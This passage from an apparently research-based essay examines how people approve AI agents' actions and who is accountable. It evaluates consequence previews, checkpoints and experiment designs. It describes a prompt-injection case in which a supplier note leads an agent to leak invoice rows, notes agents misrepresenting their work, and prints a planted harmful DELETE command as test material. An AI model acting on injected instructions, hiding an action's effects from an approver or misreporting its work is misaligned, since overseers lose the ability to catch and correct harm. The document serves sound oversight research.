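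Naming a person as the approver can also make an organisation less careful. If managers can attribute a deleted database to the engineer who approved the command, they have less reason to ask why the agent had access to it. Choudhuri and colleagues describe a "hollow orchestrator", someone who keeps the job title but can no longer follow what they are approving, so their veto is only nominal. Such a person is an easy scapegoat because the record shows that they approved the action.

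Both arguments are sound, and they conflict mainly when the named person has to be whoever was at the keyboard. Control over an agent begins with whoever sets its access and decides who reviews its actions. At Bashi, Manji made those decisions and also owned the account, but in a larger company the two roles often belong to different people. Garner Health, for example, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. If automatic review there allowed a harmful command that the employee never saw, it would be fairer to ask the company to explain its default than to ask the employee to explain the command. An employee who saw a clear warning and told the agent to continue would bear much more responsibility.

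### The Linux kernel's rule and Article 14

The Linux kernel's documentation page *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add a "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The human contributor must review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. An "Assisted-by" line identifies the AI tool.

This rule is less likely to create scapegoats than a similar one at a company might be. A kernel contributor normally decides whether to submit anything and can spend a week testing it first. An employee who has a deadline that afternoon and an agent waiting for an answer has much less freedom. But the rule is hard to enforce. The version-control program Git can add the sign-off automatically from the name in its settings, so an agent working on a contributor's computer could produce the same line the contributor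 would have added. Like the approvals at Bashi, the line would name a person without showing that they had decided anything.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the danger of relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These are close to the conditions for fairly holding an overseer responsible, although Article 14 does not specify who is to blame when oversight fails.

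For some systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as faces, Article 14 also generally requires at least two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Confirmations from two accounts would not meet this requirement if an agent operated one of them.

None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as selecting job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. An operations agent could fall under the rules if its maker intended it as a safety component in running the electricity supply or critical digital infrastructure. An ordinary coding agent would usually fall outside them, so Article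 14 would not oblige its maker to give operators a prompt they can understand.

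## Design patterns for coding and operations tools

Article 14 doesn't apply to most coding agents, so their makers decide what an operator sees before approving a command. Several design patterns could improve on the usual line of code with an "allow" button. Researchers have measured the catch rate for some of these patterns but only people's preferences for others, and they have almost never measured how responsible people feel.

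### Showing what an action will do

A consequence preview shows the operator which database a command will change, how many records it will delete and who depends on them. The main weakness of showing only the command is that even a careful reader may not know its effect.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) provides the best test. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file name looks harmless, so only the earlier steps reveal the problem.

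Eighty unpaid volunteers each used one of four approval screens and answered 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| Screen | What it showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt | A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | The tool, file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Full log | The exact action, the user's instruction and every earlier step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
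| Consequence preview | The same facts as the log, plus a sentence stating their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the facts. It is less certain that the preview works better than the log. After adjustment, people with the preview approved harmful requests 7.9 percentage points less often, but the 95 per cent credible interval runs from 19.7 points less to 3.8 points more. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, people made 7 mistakes out of 30 with each screen.

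These results concern the catch rate, which would probably be lower at work. Even with the bare prompt, people caught 45 per cent of harmful requests, over three times the rate of Anthropic's testers, probably in part because half the requests in the experiment were harmful.

A preview takes time and adds the risk that an operator will trust a summary that leaves something out. Hossain and colleagues tested the software that would supply the summaries on 120 violations. It flagged 107, missed seven and reported too little evidence for six. They did not test whether people notice a wrong summary, and they call that a necessary next study.

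The facts also have to be on the first screen. *Foresee* (2026), which describes a system that previews the results of mistakes in step-by-step tasks, reports that people looked at consequences shown in plain view but did little optional exploring. A "details" link next to a deletion would probably get few clicks.

For database and infrastructure work, the most reliable preview is often a dry run, which tests a change and reports what it would do. For example, Terraform can list what it would destroy, and a migration can run on a restored copy of the database. But a dry run can also do damage, as the comparison command did in the July incident, so it is safe only if its credentials can't reach the real system.

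### Undo for most actions, a question before the rest

Designers can show fewer approval prompts by letting the agent take reversible actions without asking and having it ask only before irreversible ones. After renaming 20 files, the agent would show "Renamed 20 files" with an "Undo" button. Before sending an email, it would show the message and wait for approval.

*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) found that most of the students it studied wanted a preview before an agent sent an email for them. Twenty computer science students used the agent OpenClaw for five everyday tasks, including drafting and sending an email to a professor. The agent sent the email without a preview. When asked what had been most confusing or risky, all 20 students mentioned this, and 18 said they wanted a preview. On a 1-to-5 scale, their wish for the agent to ask first averaged 4.65 for the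 email and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other tasks.

One student had explicitly told the agent to send the email but still thought "there should exist a guardrail to prevent it from taking final actions". Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", in which the user accepts that the agent did the job competently but regrets that it acted without asking.

They suggest that irreversibility and visibility to other people matter more than high stakes. Students had little wish to be asked first when the agent checked which version of an assignment was ready to submit, even though the stakes were higher. But the agent only identified a file in that task and submitted nothing. The email also got the lowest rating for success (3.70, against at least 4.30 for the others), so some of the regret may have been about its quality. To separate these causes, researchers would have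 to vary reversibility and visibility independently.

The study measured preference and regret. It doesn't show whether students would have caught a bad email in a preview, or how responsible they felt for one the agent sent. Someone who regrets an email may blame the agent for sending it or themselves for asking it to.

Reversibility also matters to practitioners. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2 per cent said they were less likely to allow an agent to delete files, and one interviewee relied on backups and version control to recover from mistakes. The researchers recommend that permission systems make reversibility clearer.

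Undo requires storage and engineering work, and it fails when an action is wrongly labeled reversible. Grigorev's snapshots disappeared along with the database they were meant to protect. Restoring a shop's database to its noon state also erases orders placed at one o'clock, so an action may stop being reversible within minutes. An agent that has sent a password to an outside server can't take it back. A tool should therefore offer "Undo" only if it has a tested way to restore the earlier state, and should show how long the option will last.

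### Checks in the middle of a task

Some mistakes can be undone but are harder to fix the later they are found. A checkpoint pauses the agent after several steps and shows the operator what it has done since the last check, so the operator can decide whether it should continue. This avoids both a prompt at every step and a single inspection at the end.

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) worked out where to put checkpoints. They watched eight people supervise agents and saw a recurring sequence in which people checked whether the result looked right, searched the history for the first wrong step, told the agent how to correct it and waited while the agent redid the work from there.

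Each part takes time, so the best schedule is the one with the lowest expected total. In a simple case, every step succeeds with probability *p*. Let *c* be the time to confirm a result, *d* the time to inspect one step, *f* the time to explain a correction and *r* the time to redo one step. The expected time for checking and repairing a stretch of *n* steps is then

*c* + Σ *p*<sup>*m*−1</sup>(1 − *p*)[*md* + *f* + (*n* − *m* + 1)*r*], summed over *m* from 1 to *n*,

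plus the time for the work that remains. The term *p*<sup>*m*−1</sup>(1 − *p*) is the chance that the first mistake occurs at step *m*. Longer stretches need fewer confirmations, but a mistake in one takes longer to find and spoils more work. With *p* at 0.91, three steps in a row succeed about 75 per cent of the time and twelve steps only 32 per cent. The full model allows different values for each step and works backwards from the end of the task to find the cheapest schedule.

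Forty-eight people then used a simulated agent for shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 228.9 seconds with scheduled checkpoints, 13.54 per cent less than the 264.7 seconds with one check at the end. Checkpoints reduced the time by about 29 per cent when the agent made its mistake early and 2 per cent when it made it midway, but added 4.5 per cent when the mistake came late. Thirty-nine participants (81 per cent) preferred the checkpoints, and 77 per cent disagreed that they disrupted the flow of work.

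The time saving appears to come only from runs in which the agent made a mistake, because each participant had just one run without a mistake and nothing to compare it with. When an agent makes no mistakes, checkpoints can only add time, so the saving would shrink as agents improve. The study provides evidence about time and preference, but not about felt responsibility or the catch rate. It also compared checkpoints only with a single inspection at the end, so it doesn't show that checkpoints work better than permission prompts.

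The model also assumes that the agent can redo whatever went wrong. But a checkpoint is too late if the agent has already deleted a database. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future systems require checks for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is.

### What to show at a checkpoint

A checkpoint helps only if people can find the mistake when they look. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this problem, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, Microsoft's interface for supervising a web-browsing agent, which lists the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots.

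In the opening study, people used the existing interface and missed small mistakes that changed the answer. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one, and only three of those participants noticed.

The researchers then compared three summaries of finished work. When the agent's answer was wrong, people judged it correctly 39 per cent of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52 per cent with a text summary linked to evidence, and 65 per cent with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between designs, so this ranking is tentative. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had looked reasonable, so any screen that mainly shows a sensible-looking plan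 may lead people to accept wrong answers.

In the last study, the researchers linked the requirements and assumptions to the full record of steps and compared this design with the original. Accuracy rose from 73 to 77 per cent, but the reported averages imply that people rejected 13 of 24 wrong answers with either interface, so the gain came entirely from accepting two more correct answers. People who found a mistake took 230 seconds on average instead of 271, though with so few participants this could be chance. Those who missed one were more confident in their judgement, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6.

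The new design did not change how often people caught errors, but it made them more confident when they were wrong. Green ticks beside the requirements may have contributed, since a tick appeared whenever the agent's record marked a requirement as met, even if it wasn't. A checkpoint for database work should show a tick only for something the tool has measured itself, such as a row count, and label everything else as the agent's claim. It should also list the agent's assumptions, a feature that participants praised.

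### Making operators choose or explain

To stop operators from approving by reflex, an approval screen can also require more than a click. The operator might have to choose between two workable ways to proceed with neither preselected, type the name of the database, or give a one-line reason.

Researchers call such devices cognitive forcing functions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to fields like medicine and aviation, where a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" makes an expert pause before settling on an answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested them on people making decisions with AI advice. Forcing functions reduced overreliance, meaning acceptance of bad advice, more than explaining the AI's recommendations did. This result is relevant to the catch rate, although participants judged recommendations,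 not commands.

Buçinca and colleagues also found a trade-off between how well people performed with a system and how much they trusted and liked it. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most, so the operators most inclined to click through may gain least.

Offering a real choice is most closely linked to felt responsibility, because people in the drone experiment felt less responsible when they could select only one action. But operators must be able to use the alternatives on an approval screen. If no copy exists, for example, offering "Run it on a copy first" only makes the operator easier to blame.

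Requiring a written reason has much weaker support, since neither the drone experiment nor the work on AI advice tested it on permission prompts. A written reason would give colleagues something to question later, but someone who has to write 30 a day will soon write "ok" or ask the agent to draft them, and the record will suggest more thought than went into the decision. Typing a database's name can become a habit too, so both requirements are better kept for rare actions.

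### Telling people they will have to explain

Operators see accountability instructions before any approval prompt appears. For example, a message at the start of a session might tell them that a colleague will pick two of the day's production approvals and ask about them. This is meant to counter automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated advice instead of checking it.

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka tested this bias with eighty students doing a simulated flight task. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and people with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for people without it. On six other events the aid gave a wrong instruction, and people followed an average of 3.92 of these, although the researchers had told them that the other instruments were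 always right. Removing the aid would not have been an improvement, because people with it still did better over all 100 events.

Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, found less automation bias among people who saw themselves as accountable. In an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), participants made accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. What people are accountable for seems to matter, so a company that questions its engineers only about delays should not expect more careful approvals.

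Later and related tests have had mixed results. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets with an aid that was right 60 or 80 per cent of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors only among participants whom the researchers had not made accountable. But in 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on professional pilots had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not the researchers had made them so, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors.

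The study of pilots is one of the few that connect felt responsibility with catching mistakes, but the connection is only a correlation that the researchers looked for afterwards. Being careful may lead pilots both to feel accountable and to check their instruments. The study also suggests that the instruction failed because professional pilots already answer for their flying, so one more reminder may add little. Experienced engineers could react the same way.

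Reminding people of their responsibility may do less than warning them about the tool. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), people selected job applicants with an AI dashboard. Some participants read that the system could make errors, others that they were responsible for the decision, and the rest only general information. The warning about errors led people to verify more, while the reminder of responsibility did not. People who verified more also tended to choose more suitable applicants. Being told you are responsible is different from expecting a colleague to question you, so this doesn't refute the earlier results. But it is evidence against using a banner that says "You are responsible for all approved actions", which is easy to add and mainly protects the company.

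A second approver is not a dependable substitute either. Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews missed unannounced events and followed wrong instructions as often as people working alone. Training about automation bias reduced how often people followed wrong instructions, but not how often they missed events.

How much harm accountability does depends on what happens in the review conversation. An operator who expects punishment has good reason to refuse anything unfamiliar and to keep quiet about near misses. If the prompt didn't show the danger, asking the operator to justify the approval puts them in a moral crumple zone, where they take the blame for a failure they had little control over. The review should therefore start from a copy of the screen the operator saw.

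### Reporting the outcome to the person who approved

Operators usually see that a command finished, but not what it led to. An outcome report would show the person who approved a change what happened afterwards. For instance, a day after a migration, it might read: "No records are missing. The courier app has failed 14 times since the change."

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used 163,487 Reddit posts to identify 23 ways in which agents depart from what users expect, such as overstepping their authority or misrepresenting what they did. They then asked 73 experienced users to rate these failures, and the ones users considered most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. Users who had experienced a failure thought it easier to notice than those who hadn't, so reports on outcomes may teach operators what to look for.

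These perceptions don't show that outcome reports improve the catch rate or felt responsibility. Reports could even backfire, since in the research on rare targets, constant feedback made people more reluctant to report a target. An operator who receives 40 messages a day confirming that all went well may conclude that approving is always safe. It would make more sense to report the outcomes of the few irreversible actions, and only failures and near misses for the rest.

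The report's figures should come from the database or monitoring system, not from the agent, since 62.6 per cent of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues had doubted whether agents were doing what they claimed. The report also has to reach whoever made the decision, and an automatic message to the account owner may not do that, because the owner may never have seen the prompt.

### Separate accounts and a record of who decided

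Giving each agent its own account solves a problem of accountability more than one of attention. At Bashi, for example, it was uncertain which approvals Manji had decided. An entry could instead read: "Requested by the migration agent. Approved by A. Khan at 14:06 after seeing this screen. Run by the deployment agent." If no person saw the action, the entry would name the rule or reviewing model and whoever turned it on.

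Feng and colleagues mention agent IDs and authenticated delegation of authority among existing proposals for governing agents, but their survey of interfaces doesn't test either. No study in this section shows that giving agents separate identities makes operators feel more responsible or catch more errors. The case for separate identities is that they make an accurate record possible and let a company limit each agent's access.

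This adds administrative work, because every account needs permissions, an owner and an end date. It fails if the agent can still reach the person's own credentials. For example, an agent running on a developer's laptop may find and use a saved login, and its actions will again be recorded under the developer's name. For important approvals, the person should have to confirm with something the agent can't operate, such as a fingerprint or a physical security key. Even then, the record can't show whether the person understood what they confirmed.

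Cummings argues in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that accountability could erode if an interface diminishes users' sense of moral agency. Even a perfect log would not prevent this, because the operator might still feel that the machine had made the decision.

### A database migration, before and after

An online shop stores customers' delivery notes, such as gate codes, in a column of its orders table. A developer asks an agent to "tidy up the orders table". The agent decides to move the notes to their own table and writes a migration, a script that changes the database's structure. The script creates the new table, copies the notes and deletes the old column, but it mistakenly skips notes longer than 255 characters when copying.

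In the original design, the agent asks once, with "Allow" preselected. In the redesign, the tool splits the migration. It creates the new table and copies the notes without asking, because removing the new table would undo both steps. It then compares the two sets of notes and stops before deleting the column.

| Part of the screen | Original prompt | Redesigned prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | Apply pending migrations | Delete the delivery notes column from the live shop database? |
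| Command | `npx prisma migrate deploy` | The same command, with the statement it will run: `ALTER TABLE orders DROP COLUMN delivery_notes` |
| Instruction | Not shown | You asked: "tidy up the orders table" |
| Effect | Not shown | 48,210 orders have notes. 1,312 notes are missing from the new table and would be lost. |
| People | Not shown | 211 of those orders are still awaiting delivery. |
| Recovery | Not shown | No undo. Restoring the 02:00 backup takes about 40 minutes and loses today's orders. |
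| Answers | Allow (preselected), Deny | Copy the missing notes and ask again; Delete now; Keep the column |
| Record | Approved by user | The agent that asked, the person who decided, the screen they saw and their answer |

Splitting the migration may be the most valuable change, because it doesn't depend on anyone paying attention. A single click in the original covers two reversible steps and one irreversible step, whereas the redesign keeps the old column until someone has seen the comparison. The developer could leave the column for a week, in case another program still reads it.

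The heading names the live database. The tool takes this name from the connection the command will use, because an agent that has confused the test copy with the live site would repeat the mistake in its own description. The screen also shows the developer's instruction word for word, as in the screens Hossain and colleagues tested, so the developer can see that they wrote "tidy up" and never mentioned deleting anything.

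The number of missing notes gives the developer a reason to stop, even if they don't understand the script. The 211 waiting orders show how the loss will affect people, because couriers will arrive at a locked gate without the code. The tool should compare the text of the notes as well as count them. Otherwise, a script that cut every long note to 255 characters would appear to have copied them all.

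The line about recovery prevents a common misunderstanding. The shop has a backup, but restoring it would lose a day's orders.

In the original, "Deny" leaves the developer with an unfinished job. In the redesign, the first answer repairs the problem and takes only a few minutes, so the cautious choice no longer leaves the job unfinished. None of the answers is preselected and the Enter key does nothing, so someone typing a message can't delete the column by accident. Only "Delete now" opens a box for a one-line reason, because the other two answers don't destroy anything.

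Suppose the developer chooses to copy the missing notes. The agent corrects the script, and the prompt reappears, now showing no missing notes. The developer deletes the column and enters "all notes copied" as the reason. The next day's report shows that the courier app still looks for the old column and has failed 14 times. The preview missed this because it covered only the database. The notes are safe in the new table, so the developer can repair the app. The team can also expand its next preview to check whether other programs use a column.

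The redesign also changes what the developer can fairly be held responsible for. A developer who clicked "Allow" on the original prompt caused the loss but had little chance of foreseeing it, while one who chose "Delete now" under a line about 1,312 lost notes knew what would happen. The drone and ghost-game results suggest that the second developer would also feel more responsible, though this prediction is based on games.

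### A budget for interruptions

The main objection to these patterns is that people will switch them off. Many Claude Code users already bypass permission checks, and the redesigned prompt takes longer to read than the ones they skip. One practitioner complained to Salerno and colleagues that having to click "approve" every few seconds cancels out the time an agent saves.

The objection is right about adding friction to every prompt. At the 33 seconds people took with the consequence preview, sixty prompts would take 33 minutes a day, while six would take just over three. Designers can use demanding prompts only if they remove most of the others, and a budget forces them to do so. A team might allow six full stops per operator per day. No experiment supports that number, so the team would have to adjust it by watching how often operators refuse, how long they read and how often they bypass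 the checks.

The tool should use its limited number of prompts where they prevent the most harm. Let *q* be the chance that an action is harmful, *k* the chance that the operator catches the harm if asked, *L* the time needed for repair and *t* the time the prompt takes. Asking is worthwhile if *qkL* is greater than *t*. Suppose deleting a column has a 2 per cent chance of causing ten hours of repair work, and the operator would catch half of such mistakes. Asking then saves six minutes on average and takes about half a minute. If installing a test library has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing half an hour's work, asking saves less than a second at the same catch rate, so the tool should install the library in a sandbox without asking.

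This calculation leaves out the time lost when an operator wrongly refuses an action, and it ignores that each prompt may lower the catch rate for later ones. Both are further reasons to drop prompts that save barely more time than they take. Some losses, such as leaked medical records, can't be measured in hours, so the tool should always stop for approval before actions that risk them, or forbid those actions outright.

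Sandboxes, undo and automatic review can handle most of the actions that no longer produce a prompt. Rules that operators write themselves are a riskier way to reduce prompts, since Yan's participants blocked less overreach with them. Hossain and colleagues sensibly propose that software block the violations it can establish and send a person the cases where evidence is missing, stating what is missing. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting people refuse either a single action or a whole approach, which would also reduce prompts because the agent wouldn't propose another way to delete the same column.

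When an agent reaches the limit, the next request must not be approved automatically. The agent can continue with reversible work and save irreversible actions for a single session, in which the operator decides on each one separately. Frequently reaching the limit suggests that the agent has too much access or that the task belongs in a test environment. Managers should treat this as a fault in the setup, not as slowness by the operator.

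Some people will want to turn the checks off anyway, and they may switch to another tool if theirs makes this impossible. A tool that allows it can at least limit the bypass, for example by restricting it to one project, ending it after an hour and keeping the stops for irreversible production changes.

A budget for stops can fail if teams meet it by relabelling actions. A designer who has to cut nine stops to six may reclassify three kinds of deletion as reversible, or combine them under one button. To prevent this, someone outside the product team should decide which actions count as irreversible and test that undo works.

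Most of Zhou and colleagues' participants did not find the checkpoints disruptive, which is some evidence that people will tolerate a few well-placed interruptions. But their sessions lasted about 15 minutes and the agent made a mistake in nearly every run, so the stops were usually useful. An operator who is stopped six times a day for a month and finds nothing wrong may be much less patient.

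## How to test whether an interface preserves accountability

The redesigned migration screen might save the delivery notes in the example and still fail after a month of daily use. Only testing it on people can show whether it does. An interface preserves accountability if the person who approved an action could see what it would do, could have stopped it, and can explain the decision afterwards. People can feel responsible when none of this is true, so a test has to measure that feeling separately.

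### What researchers have measured so far

No published study seems to have asked people who approve an AI agent's individual actions how responsible they feel for the results. The drone experiment by Faas and colleagues comes closest, but its participants were rescuing a drone rather than checking commands. Salerno and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that no earlier study had even looked at how developers handle individual permission requests from coding agents.

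*Whose Code Is It?* (Seo, Deldari and Mentis, 2026) measured how responsible developers felt for code they produced with AI assistants at three levels of autonomy. Developers felt less responsible when the assistant made substantial suggestions or wrote all the code than when it gave minimal help, but their willingness to accept accountability for production systems stayed the same. The experiment had 30 participants, according to *It Is Not My Code Anymore* (Camargo, 2026).

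Developers therefore answered two similar-sounding questions differently. They may feel less responsible and still recognise a professional duty, or they may just know what a professional is supposed to say. Promising to answer for a system is easier before it fails, and Camargo points out that studies like this one don't show how people would attribute the code after it had failed.

In *Delegated Minds*, Rose, Coors and Weinmann (2026) gave 138 people a writing task, with or without an AI assistant. People with the assistant felt less responsible, and in a statistical analysis, a weaker sense that the text was theirs accounted for the whole effect. That explanation is plausible, but because the experiment varied only the assistant, it can't rule out that feeling less responsible made the text seem less like their own.

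Operators can also feel responsible for work they don't fully understand. Pinto, Freitas and Ribeiro (2026), in *Is This Code Mine?*, surveyed 33 students who had built applications with coding agents. Seventeen felt responsible for the code's defects, and six of those could not have modified the code without the agent. Of the whole class, 58 per cent disagreed that they could explain any part of the code to a colleague. The students worked in pairs, and the partner who had submitted more of the changes tended to feel more ownership of the code but did not report knowing it better. An interface that only gives operators more to do might likewise increase their sense of ownership without improving their understanding.

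### What each measure misses

| Measure | How to take it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility rating | Ask how far people agree that they are responsible for an outcome | Whether they could have prevented it |
| Recall | Ask people to pick their approvals from a list that includes actions the agent never proposed | Whether they understood the actions they remember |
| Explanation | Show people an approval again and ask what the action did and why they allowed it | Whether they had that reason at the time |
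| Costly repair | Let people give up time or money to undo a loss | Whether they feel responsible or are just generous |
| Time spent | Log how long each prompt stays open | What people did in that time |
| Catch rate | Plant harmful actions and count refusals | Whether people refuse safe actions just as often |
| False refusals | Count refusals of safe actions | Whether people had another good reason, such as a clumsy approach |

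The design of a rating scale can limit the answers participants can give. Nyilasy and colleagues used a slider with one teammate at 0 and the other at 100, so participants could assign more responsibility to the AI only by taking less themselves. Those who thought both were fully responsible would have had to choose the middle, as would those who thought neither was. Separate scales for each party, like those in the drone study, avoid this problem. Didion and colleagues explain that ratings also measure only a later judgement of agency, not the immediate feeling. Intentional binding, the usual measure of that feeling, is too disputed to replace ratings.

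Operators' confidence in an agent's work is a poor substitute for measuring how often they catch its errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote code with a hidden defect. The code passed the available checks, so participants had to find the defect themselves. They missed it in 43 of 71 tasks, and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

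Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of that difference must be time spent repairing the code. Ratings of thoroughness were more informative than ratings of confidence, but only when Dissanayake and colleagues compared a person's ratings with that person's usual ones. People who generally gave high ratings did not check more than others. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably predict who would find a defect.

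Explanations are the measure closest to accountability, because an approver who must answer for a decision has to be able to say what it was. Hossain and colleagues tested comprehension along with approvals. Accuracy rose from 57.1 per cent with the bare prompt to 76.7 per cent with the full log and 81.7 per cent with the consequence preview. The difference between the log and the preview is uncertain because its interval includes zero. Workload ratings were also higher for the two fuller screens, at about 44, compared with 27 for the bare prompt.

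Researchers can check control without participants by refusing each type of action and seeing whether it runs anyway. They should also approve some actions and compare what ran with what the screen showed, because the two can differ, as Hossain and colleagues note.

Researchers also need to test the record of a session. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) describes a developer who approves an agent's change that later fails in production. Someone who reads the record later may find the approval and still not know whether anyone checked the change. The paper cites Treude, who read the terms of nine AI coding tools and found that providers make users responsible for correctness however much the tool did on its own. Researchers can give the record to someone who wasn't there and ask who made the decision, what the decision-maker saw and what they could have done instead. They can then compare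 the answers with a video of the session.

### Planting a harmful action

Real disasters are too rare for researchers to measure how often operators catch harmful actions, so researchers have to plant some. Airports have done something similar for more than twenty years. In threat image projection, software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener presses the alarm button, the software displays a message that the threat was artificial, and the screener checks the real image of the bag. If the screener lets the bag through, the software reports the miss. It records the result in both cases, so supervisors can track how often each screener catches the threats.

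A permission prompt can work the same way, as in Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers. But while a gun is recognizable in any suitcase, whether a command is harmful can depend on what the operator asked for, so a planted command has to fit the work. If an agent that has been renaming buttons proposes to wipe a disk, some people will notice the oddity instead of the danger, and others will guess that it is a test.

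Telling people about a miss may also change how they work. In the hidden-defect experiment, some tasks contained an obvious failure that the checks reported. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a flawless task came in between. These numbers are very small, and Dissanayake and colleagues found no difference overall between tasks before and after an obvious failure. Still, a catch rate measured just after feedback may be too high.

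Several safeguards are necessary:

- Nothing harmful may run. The tool should throw away the answer to a planted prompt, and the agent should have no access to the data that the prompt mentions.
- People must consent. They can agree to a study of how they work with an agent, in which the researchers will withhold some details until the end, without learning about the planted action.
- Researchers must debrief everyone. They should show the planted command, explain that nothing happened and that many people miss such commands, and let participants withdraw their data.
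- At work, the tool should reveal the plant as soon as the operator answers. Otherwise someone who approved it may spend the afternoon looking for damage, and someone who refused it may report an attack.
- The company should keep planted prompts out of its ordinary approval log and results out of performance reviews. An employee who fears for their job can't freely consent, and will refuse anything unfamiliar.

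### One experiment in full

The experiment compares a command-only prompt with a consequence prompt, which also states what data will change and whether the change can be undone. It also compares approving actions one at a time with approving them in batches of four, where the operator can exclude any action. Combining these choices gives four groups.

Participants are developers who use coding agents at work. For about an hour, they correct product descriptions for an imaginary online shop while an agent tidies the shop's database. The agent is a recording, so that everyone receives the same requests. It asks for approval of 40 actions, which one group sees on separate screens and the other sees grouped onto ten screens. In both groups, the agent takes 20 seconds to find another way after a refusal.

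One of the 40 actions is harmful. The agent's job is to delete test accounts, and it proposes:

`psql shop_live -c "DELETE FROM customers WHERE last_order < '2026-01-01'"`

A developer who reads the command can see that it would delete real customers who haven't ordered since the new year. The consequence prompt adds "Deletes 3,412 customers from the live shop. No undo." Both screens have to contain enough information to reveal the harm. Otherwise, the experiment would only confirm that the command-only group can't notice harm its screen doesn't reveal.

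The software picks the harmful action at random from six of similar severity, because any one of them might be unusually easy to catch. In the hidden-defect experiment, people resolved between 8 and 75 per cent of defects, depending on the task. The software also randomises whether the harmful action comes early, midway or late, so the researchers can test whether attention declines.

Two other actions are reasonable to approve but lead to losses. In one, the agent switches off 12 discount codes that nobody has used for a year, and a customer finds that a code no longer works. The consequence prompt lists this risk. In the other, the agent uploads product photos and the storage company loses them, which nobody writing a prompt could have predicted.

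The experiment needs these two losses because, with consequence prompts, probably only inattentive people will approve the planted deletion, which would distort the ratings. Nearly everyone will probably approve the discount codes and the photos, but a pilot should confirm that at least 95 per cent do so in every group.

When the work is over, participants go through six steps:

1. They pick their own approvals from a list.
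2. They explain three approvals, including the discount codes. Two scorers who don't know which screen a participant used mark the answers.
3. They learn about the two losses and rate from 1 to 7 how responsible they are for each. They also rate how willing they would be to explain the decision to the shop's owner.
4. They learn that one of the losses, which the software picks at random, has cut a £5 donation to charity by £2. They can restore some or all of it from their own £4 bonus.
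5. They write down what they think the study was about.
6. The researchers debrief them, pay the full donation and return any money they gave up.

The random pick in the fourth step separates responsibility from generosity. A generous person will restore the donation whatever caused the loss. If people give more after the discount codes than after the photos, the difference probably reflects what they think they owe.

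**Randomisation.** A computer randomly assigns people to the four groups, separately for those with more and less skill at reading database commands. The groups should have a similar mix of skill because in the hidden-defect experiment, beginners resolved 16.7 per cent of the defects and advanced programmers 57.1 per cent. Yan later added people to only the group that wrote rules, which this test should avoid.

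**Preregistration.** Before recruiting anyone, the researchers publish their outcome measures, sample size, exclusion criteria, analysis plan and decision rule. Faas and colleagues preregistered the drone study, while Hossain and colleagues did not preregister theirs and call their analyses exploratory. Researchers often exclude people who finish suspiciously fast, but doing so would ruin this experiment because those people may be the ones who approve by reflex. Researchers should exclude participants only for technical failure or withdrawal.

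**Decision rule.** The team adopts the consequence prompt only if all four of these hold:

| Outcome | Required result (95 per cent confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Catch rate | Higher than with the command alone |
| False refusals | No more than 2 percentage points higher |
| Quality of explanations | No more than 0.3 standard deviations lower |
| Felt responsibility for the discount codes | No more than 0.3 standard deviations lower |

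The rule doesn't require felt responsibility to rise, because a rise would not by itself protect anyone. Researchers have to choose the margins in advance. Without a margin set in advance, Yan could not claim that the three permission designs were equally good at letting necessary actions through.

### How many people the experiment needs

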